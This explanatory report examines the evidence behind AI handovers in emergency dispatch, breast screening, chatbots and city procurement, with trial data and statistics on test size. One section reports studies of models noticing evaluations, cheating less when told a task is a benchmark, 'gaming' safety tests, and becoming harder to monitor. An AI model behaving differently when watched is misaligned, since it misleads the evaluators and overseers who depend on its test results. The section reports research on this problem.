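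Scoring an AI system by its agreement with doctors also assumes that the doctors are always right. On Microsoft's hard cases, a system that agreed perfectly with the physicians would have been wrong most of the time. Doctors disagree with one another, too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician about 15 disputed answers from their retest, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range for only six.

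*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Hang Sheung Wong and Tsz Kwan Wong, 2026) tested two versions of an AI triage system on 236 past visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. One version looked up triage guidelines and similar cases before answering, and the other did not. The first agreed with senior nurses 80% of the time and the second 54%. But when the researchers grouped the five urgency levels into three, the first version under-triaged three patients and the second four. The second version mostly erred by ranking patients as too urgent, and an agreement score counts those errors together with the more dangerous under-triage.

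The researchers then used follow-up records to identify 130 patients who had turned out to be seriously ill. The better version had ranked 124 of them as high-risk, compared with 117 for the nurses who first saw them. It caught more of these patients than those nurses did, even though it disagreed with the senior nurses on about a fifth of all visits. The difference was only seven patients at one hospital, and nobody acted on the AI's rankings.

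Utah could apply the same method to renewals. Independent doctors could review every case where the AI and a doctor disagreed, without knowing which decision was the AI's. They could also review a random sample of cases where both approved the renewal, since both may have missed the same danger. The state could also add test requests that should be refused, such as one from a patient who has become pregnant while taking lisinopril, which can harm the fetus, and count how many the AI stops. It would still need to follow up with patients to find harms that neither the AI nor the doctors expected.

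## Randomised trials in emergency calls and breast screening

Utah is judging Doctronic's AI partly by whether doctors agree with its decisions. Researchers in Copenhagen and Sweden instead ran randomised trials that compared staff working with and without AI. In Copenhagen, software that listened to emergency calls made no clear difference, but the ambulance service adopted it anyway. In Sweden, AI-supported breast screening did well, and Britain responded by starting its own, much larger trial.

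### Software that listens for cardiac arrests

When someone's heart stops, a bystander has to call for help. The dispatcher must recognise the cardiac arrest and talk the caller through CPR, pressing on the patient's chest to keep blood moving. *To explain or not to explain?*, a case study of the Copenhagen system, notes that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR and that fewer than 1% of the city's emergency calls involve a cardiac arrest.

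Corti, a Danish start-up, built software that transcribes emergency calls as they happen and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. Freddy Lippert, the head of Copenhagen's ambulance service, told BloombergQuint's *The AI That Spots Heart Attacks* (2018) that the first results seemed "too good to be true". He had Corti repeat the test on new recordings, and the software did well again.

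Early publicity overstated how well the software detected cardiac arrests. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that it could spot 95% of arrests, compared with 73% for dispatchers. The published study, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019), put the software's sensitivity at 84.1%, which was still significantly higher than the dispatchers'. The software was also faster, recognising arrests in a median of 44 seconds against 54, but its positive predictive value was 20.9%, compared with 33.0% for dispatchers.

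### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the alerts helped dispatchers on live calls. From September 2018 to December 2019, whenever the software flagged a suspected arrest, a computer program randomly showed or hid the alert. The researchers used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to find out which patients had had an arrest. They excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient, which left 654 arrests.

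| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation puts the true effect on recognition between a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 7, so the alert may have helped a little.

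The trial was designed to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, based on the gap between the software and the dispatchers in the earlier study, but a gain that large was impossible. The researchers randomised only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests without help, so even perfect alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

### Why better detection didn't help

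In the 169,049 calls the software processed, it recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%, but they mostly caught the same ones. Dispatchers who were shown the software's alerts missed 22 of 318 arrests. They would have missed about 30 without the alerts, and the difference of about eight could be due to chance.

Dispatchers also had reason to distrust the alerts, because about 82% were false. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software didn't explain its predictions, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert could only keep questioning the caller. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more in using the software.

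The alerts didn't speed up recognition much either. On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds later, while those whose alert was hidden recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased lights-and-sirens dispatches by only 2.7%, which a city might accept to save lives. However, although dispatchers recognised more than 90% of the arrests in the trial, they started CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds, and the software wasn't designed to help them start instructions once they had recognised an arrest.

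The servers used in the trial were too small for the workload, and the software processed only about three-quarters of the calls. Tests on recordings could not have shown this problem. If the service had relied on the software alone, it would have caught roughly 64% of all cardiac arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did.

### What the ambulance service did next

In 2018 the city planned to use the software on all its emergency hotlines if the trial succeeded. The emergency service (Akutberedskabet) was planning to extend the method to strokes before the results came out, according to its 2019 annual report.

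After the trial failed to show a benefit, the service made the software a permanent aid for dispatchers. The regional government, Region Hovedstaden, announced this in *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". Lippert said in the article that the software made it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That is about right for the software alone compared with dispatchers. But the trial had tested whether dispatchers did better with the software, and the article didn't mention the result.

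Gregers, Kjølbye and colleagues (2022), many of whom worked for the service, acknowledged more openly in a Danish medical journal article, *Forbedring af overlevelsen efter hjertestop uden for hospital*, that dispatchers had been no faster with the alerts. They said the service had adopted the software anyway and was working to improve how staff used it. Another Danish region was introducing a similar system.

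Keeping the software was defensible, because dispatchers remained in charge and the trial found no sign that the alerts made them perform worse. But the trial didn't measure survival, so it isn't evidence that the software saves more lives. The service could have continued to hide a random half of the alerts while it retrained its dispatchers, which would have shown whether the training worked, at little extra cost.

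### The MASAI trial in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but Lund University says radiologists are in short supply. Its researchers led the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed only one reader. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to check.

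The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). A safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work. The table gives results from later analyses, except for the reduction in reading, which comes from the safety analysis.

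| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. Counting them is an important test because finding more cancers at screening isn't always good, as some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to needless treatment. If the extra cancers that AI finds are dangerous, doctors should diagnose fewer interval cancers later.

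Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one apparently avoided for every seven extra cancers found. Standard screening might have caught the others at the next appointment, in which case AI found them earlier, or they might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show which, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success, including harmless ones.

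*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and argues that this suggests a real benefit. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). It will take longer to learn whether using AI reduces deaths.

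### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This design suits a method with some other advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The margin was 20%. There were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading, so the limit for AI-supported reading was about 2.11.

The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI passed because the upper end of that range was within the 20% margin. The same result would have failed with a 10% margin. The choice of margin therefore depends on how much extra risk is acceptable in return for the time saved, and screening authorities should decide that for themselves.

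The range also includes no difference, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* still presented the 12% reduction as a finding, without mentioning the uncertainty.

Non-inferiority is a stronger result than "no significant difference", which can occur simply because a trial is small. If a trial found two interval cancers in each group of 1,000 women, the new method could still be several times worse. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference in Copenhagen doesn't prove that the alerts had no effect.

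### What trials cost and what they miss

MASAI took almost five years from the first woman's enrolment to its result on interval cancers. Most of that wait was unavoidable, because the researchers had to follow each woman for about two years to see whether a cancer appeared. A trial can be much faster when the outcome is known sooner, as in Copenhagen, where the researchers could tell from the recording of each call whether the dispatcher had recognised the cardiac arrest.

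Even a trial of MASAI's size can miss rare harms. If a software fault caused screening to miss one additional cancer in every 10,000 women, it would add about five interval cancers to the roughly 82 in the AI group, too few to distinguish from chance. In a programme that screened two million women, the same fault would lead to 200 missed cancers.

The results also come from one country's screening system. A programme that already uses one reader per mammogram couldn't halve its reading by removing a second reader. In Britain, women wait three years between screenings, so a missed cancer has longer to grow than in the two years MASAI's researchers counted.

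The software also changes. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product. Version 2.1 was available for clinical use from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final result, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether software changes too fast for trials

If a trial takes five years and a vendor releases a new version every year or two, nobody can buy the version with the best evidence. The problem is worse for general-purpose chatbots, whose developers may replace a model within months. On this view, organizations that insist on trials will either use outdated software or wait indefinitely.

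A hospital can check whether a new version still performs as well as the tested one by running both on old mammograms. Larsen and colleagues did this with two versions of Transpara, using 117,709 mammograms from Norway's screening programme. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the earlier version. It did no better on interval cancers. It gave the highest score to 89 out of 200, and the earlier version gave it to 90.

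Despite that near-tie, the new version raised 23 of the interval cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 others that had it under the old version. An upgrade can therefore leave the average unchanged while putting different women at risk. The new version also gave slightly more mammograms the highest score, which could increase the number that need two readers. A test on stored images reveals such changes in weeks, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to them.

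A trial's findings can also apply to later versions of the AI system. In Copenhagen, the main problem was that dispatchers benefited little from the alerts, and a more accurate version would not necessarily fix that. The Swedish trial tested a way of dividing work between AI and radiologists. The benefits will probably carry over to a new version if it ranks mammograms at least as well and the radiologists work in the same way.

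This reasoning works only if the upgrade leaves the system's job unchanged. Tessa's trial was sound, but it tested a different product from the chatbot that later gave diet advice. For a chatbot whose replies are not scripted, a short trial repeated after each major change would be more useful than one long trial. Benchmarks and pilots also go out of date when a model changes, though they are cheaper to repeat than trials.

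### How screening authorities have used the evidence

Gommers and colleagues concluded that health services could consider adopting AI-supported screening. Britain decided to run its own trial first, as its national screening committee had identified gaps in the evidence. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes a Scottish study that helped fill several of those gaps.

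The British trial is called EDITH. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in a trial registry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. On any given day, a clinic will use one of three methods:

- Two people read each mammogram, as they do now.
- One person reads it and AI acts as the second reader.
- AI decides whether one or two people read it, much as in MASAI.

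EDITH's designers used MASAI to set their target of at least one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000 women for further tests, a margin they chose with help from public representatives.

The design also deals with some of the problems of changing software. Each centre will use one randomly assigned AI product, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five products would take part. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will compare the participating vendors' products on the same stored mammograms. They also plan to develop a way to monitor the software after a national rollout, which could catch faults too rare for the trial to detect.

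The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI has already proved as accurate as a human at finding cancer in a mammogram. Copenhagen's software had a similar record before its trial, so EDITH needs to test the AI and radiologists working together.

The government first said EDITH would start in April 2025, but it didn't launch until 23 November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) put the cost at £10 million, or about £15 per woman. The wait for results may be a bigger drawback than the expense. If AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, the 220,000 women in the standard group will have about 220 cancers that AI would have caught at that screening. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, according to the registry entry, and the researchers need another three years to count interval cancers,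 so the full results are unlikely before late 2031.

Ireland's health service is still exploring the technology. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reported that the health service's reasons included rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. But radiographers normally take the images, and the AI in Sweden's MASAI trial reduced the work of reading them. If Ireland is mainly short of people to take mammograms, AI that reads them won't solve that shortage.

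## What evidence the deciders used and why it missed the harms

The Copenhagen and Swedish researchers ran randomised trials. Most of the other organizations handed work to AI on weaker evidence, and some apparently had none.

| Who decided | Work handed over | Main evidence | Gap between test and use | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA | Helpline support, as first announced | Trial of a scripted course | Different users, job and software | A consultant who tried the chatbot |
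| Crisis Text Line | Ranking waiting texters | Test on 45,000 conversations | No ratings for texters who gave up | No failure reported |
| Commonwealth Bank | Sorting incoming calls | 2,000 fewer calls a week | Calls are not hours of work | Staff and their union |
| Klarna | Two-thirds of service chats | Speed, repeat contacts, ratings | No count of wrong answers | Its chief executive, who spoke of "lower quality" |
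| Air Canada | Questions about fares | None made public | Reply contradicted the linked page | A customer |
| New York City | Explaining rules to businesses | One-page summary of a 2023 test | Replies changed with small changes in wording | Reporters, then auditors |
| Alaska courts | Explaining probate | 91 questions, later 16 | Few questions from outside probate | Its own testers, before launch |
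| DoNotPay | Legal documents and advice | None, the FTC alleged | No comparison with a lawyer | The FTC |
| Law firms | Research and drafting | Policies and training | Lawyers skipped the checks | Judges and opposing lawyers |
| Hospitals using Epic's alert | Watching records for sepsis | Epic's own test | Different definition of sepsis | University researchers |
| Utah | Some prescription renewals | 99% agreement on treatment plans | Planning treatment is another task | Doctors and pharmacists objected; no harm reported |
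| Copenhagen | Flagging cardiac arrests | Recordings, then a trial | Dispatchers already caught most of them | The trial's researchers |
| Swedish screening researchers | Choosing which mammograms need two readers | Trial with 105,934 women | One country, older software | No problem found so far |

The Alaska court and the Copenhagen ambulance service learned about their systems' weaknesses from people whose job was to look for them. In most of the other cases where something went wrong, the organization learned of it from a customer, a reporter, a regulator or someone else who had no part in the decision.

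### Evidence that answered a different question

Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and New York's technology office all relied on figures that were easy to collect. Holmes and colleagues call such measures brittle proxies, which look rigorous but drift away from what they are supposed to represent. In their worked example of a rail company buying software to screen job applicants, the evaluators begin with what people there want to know, such as whether the tool is "creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time". Commonwealth Bank's count of 2,000 fewer calls did not show which of these its own system was doing.

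The same paper warns that organizations may credit a model with results that come from the workflow around it. For example, a hospital that bought the sepsis alert but didn't adopt MetroHealth's procedure for responding to it might see no benefit.

A trial of an earlier version is harder to recognise as weak evidence, because the trial itself may be excellent. Tessa's trial had 700 participants and a credible result. A careful reader at NEDA would have had no reason to doubt the research, and would have needed to ask whether the chatbot on the website was still the version tested.

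Accuracy figures mislead when the system's output is only one step in the work. Holmes and colleagues distinguish between what evaluators can learn from a model's outputs alone and what they can learn only by observing the model in use. Corti's recordings could show how many cardiac arrests the software recognised, but not whether a dispatcher who was already questioning a caller would act differently after seeing an alert.

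Many hospitals got their sepsis model from a company whose patient-records software they already relied on. They could reasonably expect the alert to run smoothly, but a company that stores records well can still build a weak predictor. The number of customers may also have been misleading. If each of 170 customers assumes that others have tested the product, all 170 can adopt it without anyone testing it.

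Law firms had rules instead of tests, and a rule is not evidence that lawyers follow it.

### When costs and staffing set the date

Money, staffing and deadlines often had more influence than test results on when the AI took over. NEDA faced rising demand, higher insurance premiums and a new union when its board chair gave 1 June as the expected date for the transition to Tessa. Commonwealth Bank announced its cuts while staff were working overtime. Siemiatkowski later said Klarna had given cost too much weight. The lawyers in the Lacey and Sullivan & Cromwell cases were short of time.

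The timing doesn't prove a motive, and saving money is a legitimate reason to use AI, particularly for a charity that can't answer everyone who contacts it. But once an organization has announced a date, a bad test result would force it to reverse a public decision, so managers have less reason to run the test. The Alaska court wasn't closing another service, so it could more easily delay AVA when results were poor.

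A labour dispute can also discredit the people who know the job best. NEDA's helpline staff and Commonwealth Bank's phone staff stood to lose their jobs, so managers could easily dismiss their objections as self-interest. But managers could have checked some of those objections against their own records, such as the bank's overtime payments.

In New York, budget pressure had the opposite effect, because the new mayor removed the MyCity chatbot while he was looking for savings.

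### How a good result can miss serious harm

A test score is an average over the people in the test, so it may not hold for a different mix of users. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99% of low-risk users and 60% of high-risk ones. If 2% of the people in the test are high-risk, the chatbot scores 98.2%. If 30% of its real users are high-risk, it responds safely to only 87.3% of them overall. A similar effect may explain why Epic's model did worse in hospitals where more patients had cancer.

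Tests also miss failures in any part of the job they leave out. Doctronic's 99% agreement rate, for example, did not measure how well its AI notices a reason to stop a drug. Evaluators can easily overlook this kind of work because experienced staff do it without being asked and may never have written it down as a duty.

After a software update, the old results remain on file and still look relevant. When Cass added generative answers to Tessa, the chatbot kept its name, course and place on NEDA's website, so visitors had no sign that the evidence was out of date.

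The people who use a system supply its information and decide what to do with its answers. The models in the Oxford experiment did well when researchers described the symptoms and much worse when members of the public did. People also change their behaviour over time, which a short pilot can miss. A nurse may investigate every sepsis alert during a two-week pilot but ignore most of them by the third month, after many false alarms.

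Average scores, such as Beagle+'s 98% for safety, count every mistake equally. A chatbot that makes 20 trivial mistakes in 1,000 conversations is 98% accurate. If its developers fix all 20 but introduce one mistake that could kill somebody, its accuracy rises to 99.9%.

Some faults persist because nobody is assigned to look for them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists both Cass and NEDA as deployers of Tessa on its *Cass* page. Either could therefore have reviewed the transcripts, as the original researchers had, but the published accounts describe Cass correcting faults only after people reported them.

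### What a test with no failures can rule out

Even a test with the right users, job and software may be too small. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect score:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

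For more than about 30 tests, this is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Nearly 70,000 people contacted NEDA's helpline in 2022. The table shows the formula's results for a service of that size, assuming that each person has one conversation and that every failure harms someone.

| Conversations tested, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | People harmed out of 70,000 at that limit | Chance of having seen a fault that arises once in 1,000 conversations |
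|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 12,000 | 2% |
| 91 | 3% | 2,300 | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 830 | 22% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 84 | 92% |

These figures are limits, not estimates. A chatbot that answers 16 out of 16 questions correctly may be excellent, or it may still fail a tenth of its users. The Alaska court's lists had 16 and 91 questions. The court has not published AVA's scores, so the top two rows show the most that perfect scores could have established.

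A tester would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that arises once in 1,000. Few organizations could pay experts to write and mark that many, so small tests are better at exposing bad systems than at proving good ones safe. Maxwell needed only one conversation to find that Tessa gave diet advice, because the fault was common for the kind of question she asked.

The Beagle+ version that gave one unsafe answer in 42 could have had a true rate of unsafe answers of almost 11%. If it had given none, the upper limit would have been about 7%.

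The formula assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations real users will have, but question lists rarely are. Staff who write a list tend to include hard questions, so a perfect score is more reassuring about the subjects it covers than the formula suggests, though it gives no reassurance about subjects nobody thought to include.

Reusing a list can also inflate the score. LawDroid adjusted AVA after the first round of testing, and the court's short list includes questions that AVA had once got wrong. Repeating those questions is a good way to check that the repairs worked, but a higher score on them partly reflects the repairs, so it overstates how well the chatbot would do on new questions.

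### Why silence from users is weaker than a test

Thompson pointed out that thousands of people had used Tessa without complaining to NEDA. If an expert had checked 2,500 of their conversations and found nothing wrong, the failure rate would probably be below about 0.12%, by the rule of three. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because users complain only if they recognise the harm, connect it to the chatbot, know whom to tell and decide to report it. Someone with an eating disorder might welcome advice to cut calories and not see it as harmful.

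Suppose one in 20 harmed users complains. If 60 people have been harmed, the organization should expect three complaints, but there is still about a 5% chance that it receives none. Receiving no complaints therefore can't rule out 60 harmed people, however many others used the service. If only one in 100 harmed users complains, it can't rule out 300.

Sixty harmed people out of 2,500 users would be 2.4%, 20 times the 0.12% limit for 2,500 checked conversations. The calculation also depends on a reporting rate that organizations seldom know. They could estimate it by having an expert read a random sample of conversations, count the harmful ones, and see how many of those users had complained, but the absence of complaints was supposed to make that review unnecessary.

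A lack of complaints is more informative when users can easily notice mistakes. A bank customer will probably notice if an assistant sends money to the wrong person. But a shop owner who follows bad advice about tips may not find out for years, and a texter who dies while waiting in a crisis line's queue can't report the problem.

### Right once and right every time

Generative models can give a correct answer and then a wrong one to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 18 models from leading providers 544 prompts that most people would find easy. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming.

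The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and the related versions, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of a drop like this is arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of passing each of four independent tries has only an 89% chance of passing all four. But people who depend on a service need it to work every time, so the lower figure is closer to their experience.

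The gap was far wider for some other models. Among 12 that Kelly and colleagues single out, the rate of consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, but all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough. A vendor that rehearses a demonstration and shows the best attempt could make any of them look nearly perfect.

These scores don't predict how consistent a probate chatbot would be. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the exam is harder for AI than ordinary questions. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little for a text-only chatbot. The exam also uses single questions instead of conversations. Still, the New York auditors saw the same kind of inconsistency in a working service when the MyCity chatbot answered a question about rubbish only on the second try.

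Testers who ask each question once will often miss an intermittent fault. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing when asked once. Asking ten times would reveal the fault 65% of the time. Repeating the questions takes little computing, but somebody has to mark the extra answers.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Testers have usually assumed that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Some of the newest models can recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

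A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on it. If it does act on it, it might be more careful than usual, and the organization would then see better results than its users will. It might also misjudge what the testers want and do worse. The 96% also comes from a test of the model's behaviour, not of a helpline or a legal service.

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which a model came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models had a lower rate of good behavior in the tests than in real use. Telling a model only that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction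 when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

A small experiment with a newer model points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum writer peralice, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice tested only one task over a couple of days and calls the result very tentative.

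Developers' reports don't yet show how much this matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), another forum writer, cheema, examined Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that inspect a model's internal workings and found signs in 43% of its test transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

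An organization can't avoid test awareness by buying a model from another country. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

Test awareness explains none of the failures in the table of cases. Epic's model calculates a score from patient records and can't recognize a test, and neither could the scripted version of Tessa. Air Canada's chatbot was probably scripted too. Test awareness is a concern for organizations that now give similar work to the newest generative models. A model may respond differently to a tester's neat, textbook description of a suicidal teenager than to a teenager who rambles. Messages from real conversations are less likely to look like a test, which is another advantage of silent trials.

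If tests become less reliable, organizations will depend more on monitoring the system after launch. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is getting harder too. The warning concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the common practice of having a second AI model watch their actions and written reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

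This is a bigger problem for an assistant that buys things or files documents than for a chatbot that only answers questions, because a human reviewer who knows the subject can judge the chatbot's reply without knowing how the model produced it.

### Whether the cases are biased towards failure

Chatbots attract reporters and lawyers when they fail, but not when they give good answers. The AI Incident Database has 46 reports about Tessa, all on a single incident, so that number reflects how much attention the incident received, not how often chatbots fail.

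The resulting bias can be very large. Suppose 1,000 organizations hand work to AI, and 50 of the handovers go badly. If half of the failures and 1% of the successes make the news, the public hears of 25 failures and about ten successes. Judging from the news, someone would conclude that roughly 70% of handovers fail, when the true figure is 5%. The 13 cases here therefore can't be used to estimate what share of readiness decisions turn out badly.

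The bias runs in both directions. Companies publicise their successes, as Klarna did after one month, and some failures never become public because the people affected don't recognise them. Without random checks, it is hard to tell whether a service with no reported problems is working well or failing unnoticed.

Selection matters less when judging whether the evidence fitted the job. A trial of a scripted course for young women at risk could not show that the chatbot Tessa was ready for a helpline's callers, and that would still be true if Tessa had never given diet advice. An organization can also be lucky. Crisis Text Line's ranking software may well have saved lives, although the organization has never published the software's false-alarm rate and sensitivity together.

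It would be more useful to know whether organizations with better evidence get better results. The Alaska court tested carefully and no serious failure is known, but one court is weak evidence, and managers who test carefully may also be careful in other ways. Answering the question would require listing handovers before their outcomes were known, then checking all of them in the same way.

Hindsight also makes these decisions hard to judge, because after any failure it is easy to name the test that would have caught it. People without specialist knowledge could have seen some of the gaps at the time, including those at Air Canada and NEDA. The flaw in Epic's model was much harder to see. To find it, a hospital would have needed its own patient records, a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on billing codes, and analysts who knew to check whether doctors had ordered treatment before the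 score rose.

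## What buyers learn from vendors and what the rules require

NEDA got Tessa from Cass, and hundreds of hospitals got their sepsis alert from Epic. In both cases the vendor knew far more about the system than the organization that used it. A buyer can narrow that gap by asking questions before signing and writing conditions into the contract. Public bodies have the most formal process for this.

### How a city buys an AI system

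Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who handle technology purchases or oversight in seven US cities. Five of the cities couldn't build AI themselves. They bought it under the same rules as pencils and school buses, and a full purchase went roughly like this:

1. The city publishes a request for proposals that describes what it needs.
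2. Vendors send in detailed bids.
3. City employees score the bids. In one city, ten evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project team and the project plan, then invited the top three to give a live demonstration.
4. The city and the winner sign a contract that sets the price, the period and each side's duties. In some cities the council must approve it.
5. When the contract runs out, the city can renew it, renegotiate it or leave. The cities often didn't renegotiate, and some were reluctant to break with a vendor they already used.

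Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, so the vendor's demonstration was often the closest they came to testing it beforehand. Once the system was in use and causing harm, some employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that the contract allowed it five support calls.

The scoring criteria were also designed for ordinary software. Technology staff checked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They didn't usually ask how often the product was wrong, because buyers assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot service without considering hallucinations.

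Adding accuracy to the scoring sheet would help, but a points system lets a vendor offset poor accuracy with points from other categories. Suppose vendor A gets 14 points for its team, 13 for its plan, 13 for its price and 2 for accuracy in a test. Vendor B gets 10, 10, 9 and 12. Vendor A wins by 42 points to 41 despite its poor accuracy.

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, describe a purchasing process with two further stages, acceptance testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. In acceptance testing, representative users try the system in set scenarios to check that it meets the contract. The contract could require, for example, that staff can override every AI recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues warn that if the buyer doesn't specify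 such requirements, the vendor will decide how people supervise the system. They haven't tried their proposal on a real purchase.

### Purchases that avoid review

Much of the AI in the seven cities never went through the full process.

| Route | Why it can avoid review | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | Employees can spend up to a set limit on a city card | A generative AI pilot cost one city $5 |
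| Free tool or subscription | There is no payment to approve | An employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information |
| Donation | There is no payment to approve | The company Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software |
| Another government's contract | The city adopts terms that someone else negotiated | Cities often couldn't add their own AI conditions |
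| New feature in existing software | The city has already signed the contract | Zoom added an AI notetaker |

Cities use spending limits to decide which purchases to review, so that staff can concentrate on the riskiest. An AI system's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do, though such limits make sense for purchases like furniture. Cass ran Tessa free of charge, and the sepsis model came with record software that hospitals already had, so a review triggered by price could have missed both.

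Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches governments through such routes. They interviewed people in seven cities, mostly large ones, and didn't count purchases, so the true share is uncertain. Still, adding good questions to a city's request for proposals won't help it vet a free chatbot, because the vendor never has to respond to one.

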